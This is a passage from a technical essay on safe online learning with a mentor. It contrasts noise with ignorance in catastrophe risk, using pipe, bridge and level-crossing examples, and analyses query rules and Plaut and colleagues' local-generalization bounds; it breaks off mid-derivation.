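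The same rule would let the robot cut to $50 - 1.645 \times (1 + 10)$, or about 31.9 mm. The two standard deviations add directly because the rule allows for a pipe shallower than expected and then adds a margin for the wobble. The averaged risk at this depth is about 3.6%. The rule limits the risk in environments with 95% of the prior weight and leaves out the 5% with the shallowest pipes, so its guarantee is neither prior-averaged nor worst-case.

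### When the prior has atoms

Ignorance smooths a cliff only if the prior spreads its weight over many possible positions. Suppose builders often install pipes at exactly 40 mm. The evaluator might then give that depth a probability of 30% and spread the other 70% over a normal curve. This prior has an atom at 40 mm, meaning a single value with positive probability. With a perfect blade, the averaged risk jumps by 30 percentage points there, because 30% of the prior weight switches from safe to fatal.

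The averaged risk has Lipschitz constant $L$ exactly when the prior has a density that never exceeds $L$. A prior on finitely many depths has no density, so the averaged risk is a step function with one jump at each depth. Noise in the blade turns each jump into a slope of at most $0.4/s_n$ times the prior probability of that depth. With $s_n = 1$ mm, the depth with 30% probability adds up to 12 percentage points of risk per millimetre.

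Smoothing the averaged risk conflicts with keeping the prior-weighted guarantee, $\delta/w(\mu)$, which is available only for atoms. An evaluator who uses a countable class of pipe depths can have this bound but must accept jumps in the averaged risk. A smooth density removes the jumps, but the bound is then unavailable.

### Repeated cuts

Suppose two evaluators agree that a single cut at depth $x$ has a 1% risk of hitting the pipe. One knows where the pipe is and attributes all of the risk to the blade's wobble. The other believes the blade cuts exactly to depth but is unsure where the pipe is. They will disagree about the total risk if the robot makes 100 cuts at that depth.

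The evaluator who blames wobble treats each cut as an independent risk, so the chance of surviving all of them is again about 37%. The evaluator who is unsure about the pipe puts that chance at 99%, because if the first cut does not reach the pipe, no later cut at the same depth will.

More generally, let $\bar r$ be the averaged risk of one cut. The average chance of surviving $n$ cuts at the same depth then satisfies

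$$(1-\bar r)^n \;\le\; \int \big(1-r_\theta(x)\big)^n\, w(\theta)\,d\theta \;\le\; 1-\bar r,$$

where $r_\theta(x)$ now includes any wobble. The lower limit applies when every environment has the same risk, as with pure noise around a known pipe. The upper limit applies when every risk is 0 or 1. With 1 mm of noise and 10 mm of ignorance, a depth with an averaged risk of 1% per cut gives about a 98% chance of surviving 100 cuts. That is close to the figure for pure ignorance, because most of the risk comes from the pipe's position.

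*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a coin. One agent believes that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. Another believes that it always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that this is heads. Both give the next toss a one-third chance of tails, so checking their predictions one toss at a time cannot tell them apart. But they give different probabilities to $\tau$ tails in a row: $1/3^\tau$ for the first agent and still $1/3$ for the second. Wen and colleagues explain that future outcomes depend on one another when the environment is unknown, even if they are independent once it is known.

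### A thousand copies in one world

Whether outcomes are linked matters even more when many copies of a learner act at once. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 robots into 1,000 identical flats, where the pipes are all at the same depth, and each robot makes one cut at a depth with a 1% risk. As with the company's 100 copies, noise and ignorance give the same expected number of losses, here 10. Independent wobble would almost certainly destroy about 10 robots, while ignorance of the shared pipe depth would create a 1% chance of losing all 1,000.

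The two cases also call for different precautions. If the risk comes from ignorance, the developer can send one robot first and wait. One successful cut shows that the depth is safe in every flat, and a failure means losing one robot and one flat instead of 1,000 of each. This lowers the expected number of explosions from 10 to 0.01. If the risk comes from wobble, one successful cut provides almost no information about the other 999. Sending one robot first also requires having more than one, so a learner that exists only once cannot use this precaution.

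Another way to handle shared ignorance is to vary the actions. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. If it recommends the two films with the best individual chances, 62% each, there is a more than 10% chance that the user likes neither. A pair with individual chances of only 50% is safer, because each type of user almost certainly enjoys one of the two films.

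### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians and machine learning researchers usually call noise "aleatoric uncertainty" and ignorance "epistemic uncertainty". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can resolve only the second by checking a dictionary.

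Hüllermeier and Waegeman also show how averaging hides the difference between noise and ignorance. A learner gives heads a probability of one half whether it knows for certain that a coin is fair or considers every possible bias equally likely. They say that the epistemic part of the uncertainty has been "averaged out". The difference reappears over repeated tosses, because the chance of two heads in a row is $1/4$ for the coin known to be fair and $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$ for the coin of unknown bias $\alpha$.

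Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of a learner's uncertainty matters when the learner can refuse to act, delay or look for more information, as it often can. Their argument applies to a learner that can abstain or query a mentor. It answers a common Bayesian reply that a learner forced to act doesn't need to know where its uncertainty comes from.

According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a plain set of candidates arguably represents ignorance better than a probability distribution does. Adding a candidate to a set represents greater ignorance without affecting the other candidates, whereas giving one candidate more weight in a distribution leaves less for the rest. Similarly, a worst-case safety guarantee uses only the set of environments, while a prior-averaged guarantee also needs their weights.

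Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure. In his example, a hidden fair coin determines the label of every input in one region. All the training data comes from another region, where the labels don't depend on the coin. More of that data never reduces the learner's uncertainty about the first region, although one observation from there would remove it.

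The robot is in a similar position. If it makes a million grooves at 20 mm, it learns that the pipe is deeper than 20 mm, but next to nothing about whether the pipe is at 40 mm or 60 mm. Cutting deeper could settle this but would risk an explosion, while a pipe detector could settle it safely. Young calls such uncertainty "mechanism-reducible", meaning that it disappears only if the data comes from a different source.

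Young also criticizes a common way to measure ignorance, which is to train several neural networks separately and see how much they disagree. He proves that under some kinds of training, their disagreement shrinks to zero while the ignorance stays the same. In those cases, agreement among the networks is not evidence that the robot has learned where the pipe is.

### Does the distinction depend on the model?

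The main objection to distinguishing noise from ignorance is that no uncertainty is inherently one or the other. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory otherwise, so the classification depends partly on the modeller. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the standard example of a coin toss. The toss is random to someone watching, but a person who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance.

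Modellers can move uncertainty between the aleatoric and epistemic classes without changing anything in the world. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two groups of data points that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. They say that adding features generally reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model is harder to fit. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* describes the same trade-off in earthquake models, where simpler models have more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) remarks that all uncertainty is epistemic in the philosophical sense.

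*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) objects that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities, including the randomness of the data, the spread of a model's parameters and the improvement expected from more data. It proposes starting from the decision at hand and the loss it could cause. It also points out that an action can be optimal under a learner's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

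These critics are largely right about the labels, but anyone who states a safety theorem still has to specify what stays fixed and what the probability ranges over. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) does this formally for a flip of one of two coins, by listing every combination of coin and outcome and counting an event as epistemic if it depends only on which coin is in use. For the robot, we can similarly let $\theta$ define the environment. A worst-case guarantee then limits the risk at every $\theta$, while a prior-averaged one limits only the average risk over $\theta$.

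The wobble can also be treated as ignorance about the state of the motor. This requires a larger class in which each environment specifies both the depth of the pipe and the exact wobble of every future cut, so each environment's risk is 0 or 1. The averaged risk does not change, because the average still covers the same depths and wobbles. The survival figures of 37% and 99% also stay the same.

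The worst-case risk does change. If the evaluator knows $\theta$ and the robot aims three standard deviations short of the pipe, the worst-case risk of one cut is about 0.1% in the original class and 100% in the larger class, where some environments contain a wobble big enough to reach the pipe. The critic has shown that worst-case guarantees depend on the choice of class, but not that a low average implies a low worst case in either class.

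A quantity usually counts as noise if it varies between cuts. If an arm always cuts 1 mm too deep, the error is unknown but constant, so it is better treated as part of the environment, like the pipe's depth. The same quantity can play both roles. If different builders choose the pipe depth independently in each flat, the depth acts like noise across 1,000 flats, but it is still ignorance for a robot that makes 100 cuts in one of them.

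The amount of noise may itself be uncertain. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, point out that engineers estimate the randomness of wind from limited records, so their description of it partly reflects ignorance. Similarly, if the evaluator assumes the robot's blade wobbles by 3 mm and it really wobbles by 1 mm, the slope is three times as steep as the evaluator thinks, even if they know exactly where the pipe is.

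In Plaut and colleagues' model, the function $\mu$ gives a probability within one environment, so it can include the blade's wobble. Their local-generalization assumption limits how much worse it can be to copy the mentor's action from a nearby input, and the limit $L$ must hold for $\mu$ itself. Wobble can therefore help satisfy the assumption, but the evaluator's uncertainty about $\theta$ cannot.

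## Why averaged smoothness can fail in the actual environment

A lorry driver wants to cross an old bridge that holds any load up to $\theta$ tonnes and collapses under anything heavier. An engineer studies the records and gives $\theta$ a normal prior with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. For a lorry weighing 7.67 tonnes, the averaged risk is $\Phi(7.67 - 10) = \Phi(-2.33)$, or about 1%. For any fixed $\theta$, however, the risk is either 0 or 1, so the crossing is harmless if the limit is 8 tonnes and fatal if it is 7.5.

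As with the gas pipe, the averaged risk rises slowly, here by about 2.6 percentage points per tonne, while the risk on the actual bridge jumps from 0 to 100% at its limit.

For one crossing, the engineer's 1% is a reasonable summary of the records. Problems arise when a learner repeatedly relies on the averaged curve's gentle slope to copy actions between similar inputs.

### A threshold problem

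Suppose a self-driving lorry is approaching a level crossing when the warning lights start to flash. Let $x$ be its distance from the crossing, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lorry is close, it can no longer brake in time, so it must go, because trying to stop would leave it on the tracks. If it is further away, it must stop, because going would put it in front of the train. The right action changes at a distance $\theta$, which depends on the brakes and is the same in every round. To keep the problem simple, assume that exactly one action is safe at each distance and that the other is always fatal:

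$$\mu_\theta(x,\text{go}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \le \theta\\ 0 & \text{if } x > \theta\end{cases} \qquad \mu_\theta(x,\text{stop}) = 1 - \mu_\theta(x,\text{go}).$$

The mentor is a remote driver who knows $\theta$ and is always right.

Local generalization limits the cost of handling input $x$ by copying what the mentor did at another input $x'$. In this problem, copying costs nothing if $x$ and $x'$ are on the same side of $\theta$. If $\theta$ lies between them, copying is fatal and the cost is 1. Under a uniform prior on $[0,1]$, the average cost is the probability that $\theta$ lies between the two inputs:

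$$\Pr(\theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } x') = |x - x'|.$$

So local generalization holds on average, with $L = 1$.

For any fixed $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1, copying across $\theta$ incurs a loss of 1 however close the two inputs are, so no finite $L$ is large enough. Local generalization therefore fails in each of these environments, even though it holds for their average.

The averaged statement is true for two inputs chosen without any information about $\theta$. It can fail once we condition on something that carries information about $\theta$, such as a mistake, an answer from the mentor, or the choice of inputs.

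### The cost of a mistake

Plaut and colleagues bound regret by multiplying the number of mistakes by the largest possible loss from one mistake. A learner that copies only from inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ loses at most $L\varepsilon$ per mistake if $L$ is valid in the environment it faces. Using the averaged $L = 1$ instead gives a badly wrong bound.

Suppose a learner will face a million inputs drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. It divides the interval into 10,000 cells of width 0.0001, queries the mentor on the first input in each cell, and copies that answer for every later input in the cell. It therefore queries the mentor in at most 1% of the rounds.

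Mistakes are possible only in the cell that contains $\theta$, where about 100 inputs land. The position of $\theta$, the queried input and any later input are three independent uniform points within the cell, so each is equally likely to be the middle one. A later input is on the wrong side of $\theta$ when $\theta$ lies between it and the queried input, which has probability one third. If the run could continue after a fatal action, the learner would make about 33 mistakes. Multiplying 33 by an assumed catastrophe risk of 0.0001 per mistake gives a total risk of 0.33%.

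In fact, each mistake has a cost of 1. The learner survives only if all the inputs in $\theta$'s cell fall on the same side of $\theta$. With $N$ inputs in the cell, and $\theta$ at a fraction $u$ of the way across it, this has probability $u^N + (1-u)^N$. Averaged over $u$, that is

$$\int_0^1 \big(u^N + (1-u)^N\big)\,du = \frac{2}{N+1}.$$

For $N = 100$, the learner has about a 2% chance of survival, so its risk, averaged over the prior, is about 98%.

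More rounds and finer cells make the discrepancy worse. Here are the figures when the number of cells is $T^{2/3}$:

| Rounds | Cells | Expected mistakes | Mistakes times cell width | Averaged risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 33 | 0.33% | 98% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 333 | 0.033% | 99.8% |

As $T$ grows, the true risk tends to 1 even though the number of mistakes times the cell width tends to zero. The vanishing product therefore does not prove subconstant regret.

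The same multiplication would be valid in a gentler set of environments, where a wrong action at $x$ is fatal only with probability $|x - \theta|$. There $L = 1$ holds for every $\theta$, because any $\theta$ between $x$ and $x'$ is closer to $x$ than $x'$ is. Copying across a distance $d$ is wrong with probability $d$, and a wrong action is then fatal with probability $d/2$ on average, so the averaged probability of a fatal action is $d^2/2$. With the cliff, copying is still wrong with probability $d$, but every wrong action is fatal, so the averaged probability is $d$.

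The faulty argument uses the same small distance twice. The average harm from copying is small only because mistakes are rare. Counting the mistakes already uses that fact, so we cannot also assume that each mistake does little harm.

A careful Bayesian would avoid this error by averaging survival over the whole run, which gives the correct 98%. The error comes from using a single-round property that holds on average across environments in a proof that needs it to hold in each environment.

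### Learning removes the smoothness

The mentor's answers also change the average. Suppose that the furthest input at which the mentor said "go" is $\ell$ and the nearest at which the mentor said "stop" is $u$. The threshold must then lie in the bracket between them, whose width is $b = u - \ell$. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is uniform on the bracket. For two inputs inside it,

$$\Pr(\theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } x' \mid \text{answers so far}) = \frac{|x-x'|}{b}.$$

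The averaged Lipschitz constant has risen from 1 to $1/b$.

Before any queries, copying between two inputs that are 0.001 apart has a 0.1% chance of being fatal. Once the learner has narrowed $\theta$ to a bracket that contains both inputs, the chance is 10% if the bracket has width 0.01 and 50% if it has width 0.002. Each query at the midpoint of the bracket halves its width and doubles the smoothness constant, so ten such queries raise the constant to 1,024 and twenty raise it to about a million. As the learner closes in on $\theta$, its averaged risk curve approaches the abrupt jump in the actual environment.

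These figures are consistent with the original average. If $[0,1]$ is divided into 100 brackets of width 0.01 and both inputs are in the same one, there is a 1% chance that $\theta$ is also in that bracket, and then a 10% chance that it lies between the two inputs. The product is the original 0.1%. In the other 99% of cases, copying is perfectly safe.

Smoothness that comes from noise would remain, because knowing where the pipe is does not steady the robot's blade.

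A learner could keep its prior and continue using $L = 1$. This would not make copying safer, because the mentor's answers have already shown where the danger is. Distance to a familiar input is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself. An input 0.001 from the nearest "go" can be certainly safe to copy, if another "go" lies beyond it, or only 50% likely to be safe, if a "stop" lies 0.001 away on the other side.

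### Inputs that close in on the threshold

So far the inputs have been independent of $\theta$. Suppose instead that each new input is the midpoint of the current bracket. The first input is 0.5. The next is 0.75 if $\theta$ is at least 0.5, and 0.25 otherwise. Continuing this way, the inputs converge to $\theta$.

At every midpoint, the two halves of the bracket are equally likely to contain $\theta$. "Go" and "stop" each have a 50% chance of being fatal, so a learner that does not query is guessing on a fair coin flip. Surviving shows that it guessed correctly, which halves the bracket, but the next input is the midpoint of the new bracket. After ten rounds without a query, the chance of survival is

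$$2^{-10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024} \approx 0.1\%.$$

This is the average over the uniform prior, under which local generalization held with $L = 1$.

The correct action in round $t$ depends on the $t$-th binary digit of $\theta$. Under a uniform prior, these digits are independent fair coin flips, so the ten rounds are equivalent to the earlier example of ten separate Heaven or Hell choices. Every learner that skips these queries does at least this badly for some $\theta$.

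A learner that decides whether to query based on distance stops asking too early. In round $t$, the input is $2^{-t}$ from each end of the bracket. If the learner queries only when the nearest familiar input is more than 0.01 away, it will ask in the first six rounds and then act alone. From round seven onwards, every input is close to both a known "go" and a known "stop", and each action is as likely to be wrong as right.

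In the gentler environments, this learner would be fairly safe. A wrong action in round $t$ would be fatal with probability at most $2^{-t}$, so the total risk from round seven onwards would be at most

$$2^{-7} + 2^{-8} + \cdots = 2^{-6} \approx 1.6\%.$$

Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that a learner can handle thresholds safely, with few queries, even if an opponent picks every input. Their proof requires a finite $L$ in the environment itself.

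Two measures of complexity capture the difference between random and hostile inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in a class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold gives "stop" at one distance and "go" at a greater one. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force by choosing each input based on earlier answers. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives thresholds on $[0,1]$ as a standard example of a class with VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent can keep bisecting the interval because there is another distance between any two.

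Real sensors have limited precision, so the bisection eventually ends. If the lorry measures distance in steps of 0.001, ten midpoints are enough to locate $\theta$ to within one step. A learner could query in all ten rounds, but it would have to decide when to query based on where the inputs lie in the bracket, because a rule with a radius of 0.01 would still stop querying after six.

### Querying only inside the bracket

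Thresholds have a structure that a learner can use instead of smoothness. If "go" is right at one distance, it is right at every shorter distance, and if "stop" is right at one distance, it is right at every greater one. A learner that knows this can follow a simple rule:

- at or below $\ell$, go;
- at or above $u$, stop;
- strictly between $\ell$ and $u$, query the mentor.

Until the mentor first says "go" or "stop", the learner uses the end of the interval as the missing end of the bracket and treats that end as unknown. With this rule the learner never makes a mistake, for every $\theta$ and every sequence of inputs. The argument does not depend on a prior or a finite $L$.

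The remaining question is how often the learner has to ask. Suppose the inputs are independent and uniform. The learner queries in round $t$ only if the new input is closer to $\theta$ than every earlier input on the same side. Among the first $t$ inputs, at most one is the closest from below, and each of the $t$ is equally likely to be that one. The chance that it is the newest is therefore at most $1/t$. The same holds from above, so the chance of a query in round $t$ is at most $2/t$, and the expected number of queries is at most

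$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{2}{t} \;\le\; 2(1+\ln T).$$

For a million rounds, this is about 30. The learner with 10,000 cells made hundreds of times as many queries and had a 98% chance of catastrophe.

The argument holds for any inputs drawn independently from a single distribution, uniform or not, and the learner need not know that distribution. Goel and colleagues analyse the same rule for a learner that abstains inside the bracket and sees the right answer afterwards. This learner makes no mistakes, and on independent inputs it abstains at most about $2\log T$ times.

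Goel and colleagues also let an adversary insert its own inputs among the independent ones. For thresholds, these inputs cannot cause a mistake. They can only narrow the bracket, so they do not increase the expected number of abstentions on the independent inputs. Goel and colleagues do not count abstentions on inserted inputs against the learner. However, each inserted input can require one more query to the mentor, which takes the mentor's time.

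An opponent who controls every input can start near 0 and move up towards $\theta$ in tiny steps, so that every input falls inside the bracket and the learner must ask every time. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) studies the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions by counting them separately. Suppose there are 1,000 possible thresholds. If the learner is allowed to make mistakes, it can always take the action that is correct under most of the remaining thresholds. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. If no mistakes are allowed, the learner may need 999 queries, because each answer may rule out only one threshold.

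### How far the rule extends

The bracket is an example of a disagreement region, the set of inputs on which the rules that fit all past answers still disagree. A learner can do the same for any known class of rules by querying only inside this region. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed such an algorithm, CAL, in 1994. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains that the number of queries CAL makes depends largely on how quickly the probability of the region shrinks.

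The star number of a class helps show when the chance of a query shrinks quickly. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a rule with the following property. For each input in the set, another rule in the class disagrees with the first on that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set. For thresholds the star number is 2, because only the nearest input on each side of $\theta$ can change by itself. The earlier argument works for any class with a finite star number $s$. Among the first $t$ inputs, at most $s$ have an answer that the answers to the others don't determine, so the chance of a query in round $t$ is at most $s/t$. The expected total number of queries over $T$ rounds is at most $s(1+\ln T)$.

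Other simple classes have an infinite star number. Suppose that "go" is right inside one unknown interval and "stop" is right everywhere else. However many inputs there are, a short enough interval can change the answer from "stop" to "go" on any one of them without affecting the others, so many "stop" answers still do not show that the next input is safe. The disagreement region can therefore cover almost all of $[0,1]$ for a very long time.

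Plaut and colleagues prove that, without local generalization, any learner whose share of queries tends to zero has a worst-case regret that tends to 1 on the class of intervals, even when inputs are independent and uniform. Their proof divides $[0,1]$ into many equal sections and picks one at random to be the interval where "go" is right.

For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and at most 100 queries, the learner has at most a 1% chance of querying inside the special section before acting there. About 100 inputs will land in that section, so a learner that keeps stopping will almost certainly stop there and die. If it instead tries "go" in a section it has not queried, it has probably chosen the wrong section. Its overall risk is about 99%, although the class has a VC dimension of only 2.

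Even simple classes need a suitable kind of extra structure. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) presents a related algorithm whose disagreement region shrinks by a third with each update. The algorithm relies heavily on the region's linear order, both to divide it into thirds and to avoid discarding the correct rule. Goel and colleagues' more general learner, for classes of VC dimension $d$, needs to know the distribution of the independent inputs. Its total error, of order $d^2\log T$, counts both mistakes and unnecessary abstentions. In some regions, it deliberately predicts so that it can learn from being wrong, which would be unacceptable if one mistake were fatal.

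The bracket rule also depends on the class being right. Its guarantee covers every threshold, but only if a single threshold separates "go" from "stop". Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5, but a short uphill stretch also makes "stop" the right action between 0.20 and 0.21. Once the mentor has said "go" at some distance above 0.21, the learner will go at every shorter distance without asking. It then has a 1% chance of a fatal error in each round, and it won't discover the danger by querying, because it queries only inside the bracket.

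### When an average does transfer

On the bridge, a higher limit never makes a crossing more dangerous. This ordering allows us to draw a conclusion about the actual bridge from the average. Let $p(\theta)$ be the risk when the limit is $\theta$, and suppose that it never increases with $\theta$ and has an average of at most $\delta$ under the prior. Let $W(\theta)$ be the prior probability of a limit at or below $\theta$. All of those bridges are at least as dangerous as the actual one, so together they contribute at least $W(\theta)\,p(\theta)$ to the average. Therefore

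$$p(\theta) \le \frac{\delta}{W(\theta)}.$$

This resembles the prior-weighted guarantee, but it divides by the weight of all environments at least as dangerous as the true one, instead of the weight of the true one alone. It therefore works for continuous priors. With $\delta = 0.001$, the risk is at most 0.2% if the true limit is at the prior's median and at most 1% if it is at the 10% quantile.

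With a cliff, the risk of one crossing is either 0 or 1, so any bound below 1 means that the crossing is safe. The bound is below 1 whenever the true $\theta$ lies above the prior's $\delta$-quantile, the value with a fraction $\delta$ of the prior weight below it. For the 7.67-tonne lorry, the averaged risk is about 1%, and the 1% quantile is about 7.67 tonnes. If the true limit is 8 tonnes, the bound is below 1 and the crossing is safe. If the limit is 7.5 tonnes, which is at about the 0.6% quantile, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

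The engineer cannot tell from the prior alone whether the true limit is above the quantile, but other evidence may settle the question. If a reliable load test shows that the bridge holds 8 tonnes, the 7.67-tonne crossing is safe regardless of the prior.

The ordering has to hold over the learner's whole run, and adaptive behaviour can break it. Suppose a driver first takes 7 tonnes across a bridge and returns with 12 if it does not creak. The bridge creaks under 7 tonnes if its limit is below 9. If the limit is 8, the bridge creaks and the driver gives up, unharmed. If the limit is 10, the bridge does not creak and then collapses under the 12 tonnes, so the stronger bridge is more dangerous for this driver. The level crossing has no fixed ordering either, because a low $\theta$ endangers a lorry that goes and a high $\theta$ endangers one that stops.

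Continuity across environments can help when they have no ordering. The earlier bound was $\delta/w(B) + \eta$, where $w(B)$ is the prior weight of a group of similar environments and $\eta$ limits how much the risk varies within the group. Suppose vibration makes the effective load on the bridge vary with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. The risk then changes by at most 40 percentage points per tonne of $\theta$. Let the true limit be 9.5 tonnes and the averaged risk 0.1%. Limits between 9.44 and 9.56 tonnes have a combined prior weight of about 4.2%, so the average risk within that group is at most 2.4%. The risk at 9.5 tonnes can differ from the risk elsewhere in the group by at most another 2.4 points, so the actual risk is at most 4.8%. The ordering of the bridges gives a much better bound of about 0.3%, but the continuity argument doesn't need it.

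Without vibration, the risk of carrying $x$ tonnes jumps from 1 to 0 as the limit $\theta$ rises past $x$. Any group of limits that extends to both sides of $x$ contains bridges that collapse and bridges that hold. The variation $\eta$ is then 1, however narrow the group is, so the bound allows any risk.

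## Worst-case guarantees that rely on similarity between inputs

In the level-crossing example, copying between nearby inputs did little harm only on average over $\theta$. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that it does little harm in every environment of their class, and they limit how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. Under these assumptions, they prove that a learner can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

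### Local generalization

Local generalization is the requirement that for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Both terms give the chance of avoiding catastrophe on input $x$, the first when the learner does what the mentor would do on $x$ and the second when it does what the mentor would do on $x'$. The function $\mu$ may change from round to round in response to the learner's behaviour, as long as the inequality holds in every round.

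The inequality limits the risk added by copying the mentor's action from another input, but an action's risk can still change abruptly between inputs. Suppose a mentor driver always brakes. The risk of braking may jump at the edge of an icy patch, but copying "brake" from dry road to ice adds no risk, because the mentor would brake there too. An erratic mentor, however, might take a safe action on one input and a fatal one on an almost identical input. Copying the fatal action to the first input then raises the risk by 1, even if each action's risk is the same on every input.

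If the mentor always takes the safest action, we can bound the risk of copying its action from a similar input by assuming only that each action's safety changes gradually between inputs. Suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Let the mentor take action $a$ on $x$ and $a'$ on $x'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are a distance $D$ apart. On $x'$, $a'$ is at least as safe as $a$. Moving from $x'$ to $x$ can lower the safety of $a'$ by at most $LD$ and raise that of $a$ by at most $LD$, so on $x$, $a'$ is at most $2LD$ less safe than $a$.

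### Too many independent sections

Local generalization alone does not guarantee safety with few queries. Plaut and colleagues prove this with uniform inputs on $[0,1]$, two actions and a perfectly safe mentor. They divide the interval into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the edges, but its risk rises linearly to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the better action can switch between sections without a sudden jump in risk. A separate coin flip determines the better action in each section, so a query in one section provides no information about the others.

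With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 100 queries and $L=1$, at least 9,900 sections never receive a query, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. Each section receives about 100 inputs, so the learner makes about 495,000 errors, each with an average risk of 0.0025%. No single error is likely to be fatal, but the risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of survival is about $e^{-12.4}$, or 4 in a million.

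The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With a million sections, the total risk would be only about one eighth, because the wrong actions would be so mild. With 100 sections, the learner could query every one. Plaut and colleagues use about $\sqrt{QT}$ sections, where $Q$ is the largest expected number of queries in any environment. They prove that if the share of rounds with a query tends to zero, the learner's worst-case regret is at least a constant times

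$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}}.$$

For such a learner, this grows without limit as $T$ grows. In the worst case, the learner's chance of survival then tends to zero, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

Regret can exceed 1 here because this theorem defines it as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the learner's. This measure is stricter than the plain difference. If the mentor has a 1% chance of survival and the learner 0.1%, the plain difference is 0.009, but the difference in logarithms is 2.3. To keep the mentor's logarithm finite, the paper assumes that the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in any round never falls below some positive number.

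The expected regret in this theorem averages over the uniform inputs and the learner's randomness. The coin flips that choose the better actions are used only in the proof, as in Heaven or Hell.

### Limits on the mentor's policy and the inputs

In the sectioned example, the mentor's policy can follow any pattern across the sections, so the VC dimension of the policy class equals the number of sections and grows with $T$. The positive theorem rules this out. It assumes that the learner knows a class $\Pi$ containing the mentor's policy, and that one of two conditions holds:

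- $\Pi$ has a finite Littlestone dimension, so even an opponent who chooses every input can force only a limited number of mistakes;
- $\Pi$ has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth.

Thresholds fail the first condition but can satisfy the second. Inputs are σ-smooth if each is drawn from a distribution that gives every set of inputs at most $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a uniform distribution. An opponent may choose a new distribution each round, based on everything that has happened so far. With $\sigma = 0.1$ on $[0,1]$, the opponent can confine the next input to an interval of length 0.1 but not to a shorter one.

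This stops the bisecting opponent in the level crossing example. Once the interval around $\theta$ is 0.0001 wide, the next input has at most a 0.1% chance of landing inside it.

### The algorithm

The learner combines a standard online learning algorithm called Hedge with a check for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge keeps a weight on each of a finite list of candidate policies, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and lowers the weights of policies that give wrong answers. Each round goes roughly as follows:

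1. Hedge picks a policy, which proposes an action.
2. With a fixed probability $p$, the learner asks the mentor and uses the answer to update Hedge's weights.
3. Otherwise, the learner finds the nearest stored input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none within distance $\varepsilon$, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
4. If there is one within $\varepsilon$, the learner takes the proposed action.

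The random queries sample Hedge's errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The distance check limits the harm from the remaining errors. If Hedge wrongly proposes "go", the learner goes only if the mentor said "go" on an input within $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so local generalization limits the harm to $L\varepsilon$.

Since $\Pi$ may be infinite, Hedge uses a finite list that approximates it. For thresholds on $[0,1]$, a list of 10,000 evenly spaced thresholds comes within 0.0001 of any threshold. For a general class of VC dimension $d$ with inputs in $n$ dimensions, the paper's upper bound on the list's length is $(41/\varepsilon^n)^d$, which is about $10^{56}$ when $d=10$ and $\varepsilon^n = 0.0001$. The learner has to go through the whole list in every round, so the theorem does not by itself give a practical algorithm. Plaut and colleagues suggest that more efficient methods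 from ordinary online learning could replace the list.

### Mistakes times the cost of each

Call a round a mistake if Hedge's proposed action differs from the mentor's. The regret, measured as the plain difference in survival, is then at most

$$L\varepsilon \times \text{(number of mistakes)}.$$

This is the multiplication that went wrong at the level crossing. It is valid here because $L$ holds in the actual environment.

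For σ-smooth inputs, the proof sets $p = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon^n T}$ and bounds the expected number of mistakes by

$$T\varepsilon^n\left(d\,\log\frac{41}{\varepsilon^n} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term comes from Hedge's learning and the second from approximating $\Pi$ with a finite list. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces both the number of mistakes and the harm from each, but requires more queries. The paper chooses $\varepsilon = T^{-2/(2n+1)}$, which makes the expected regret at most of order

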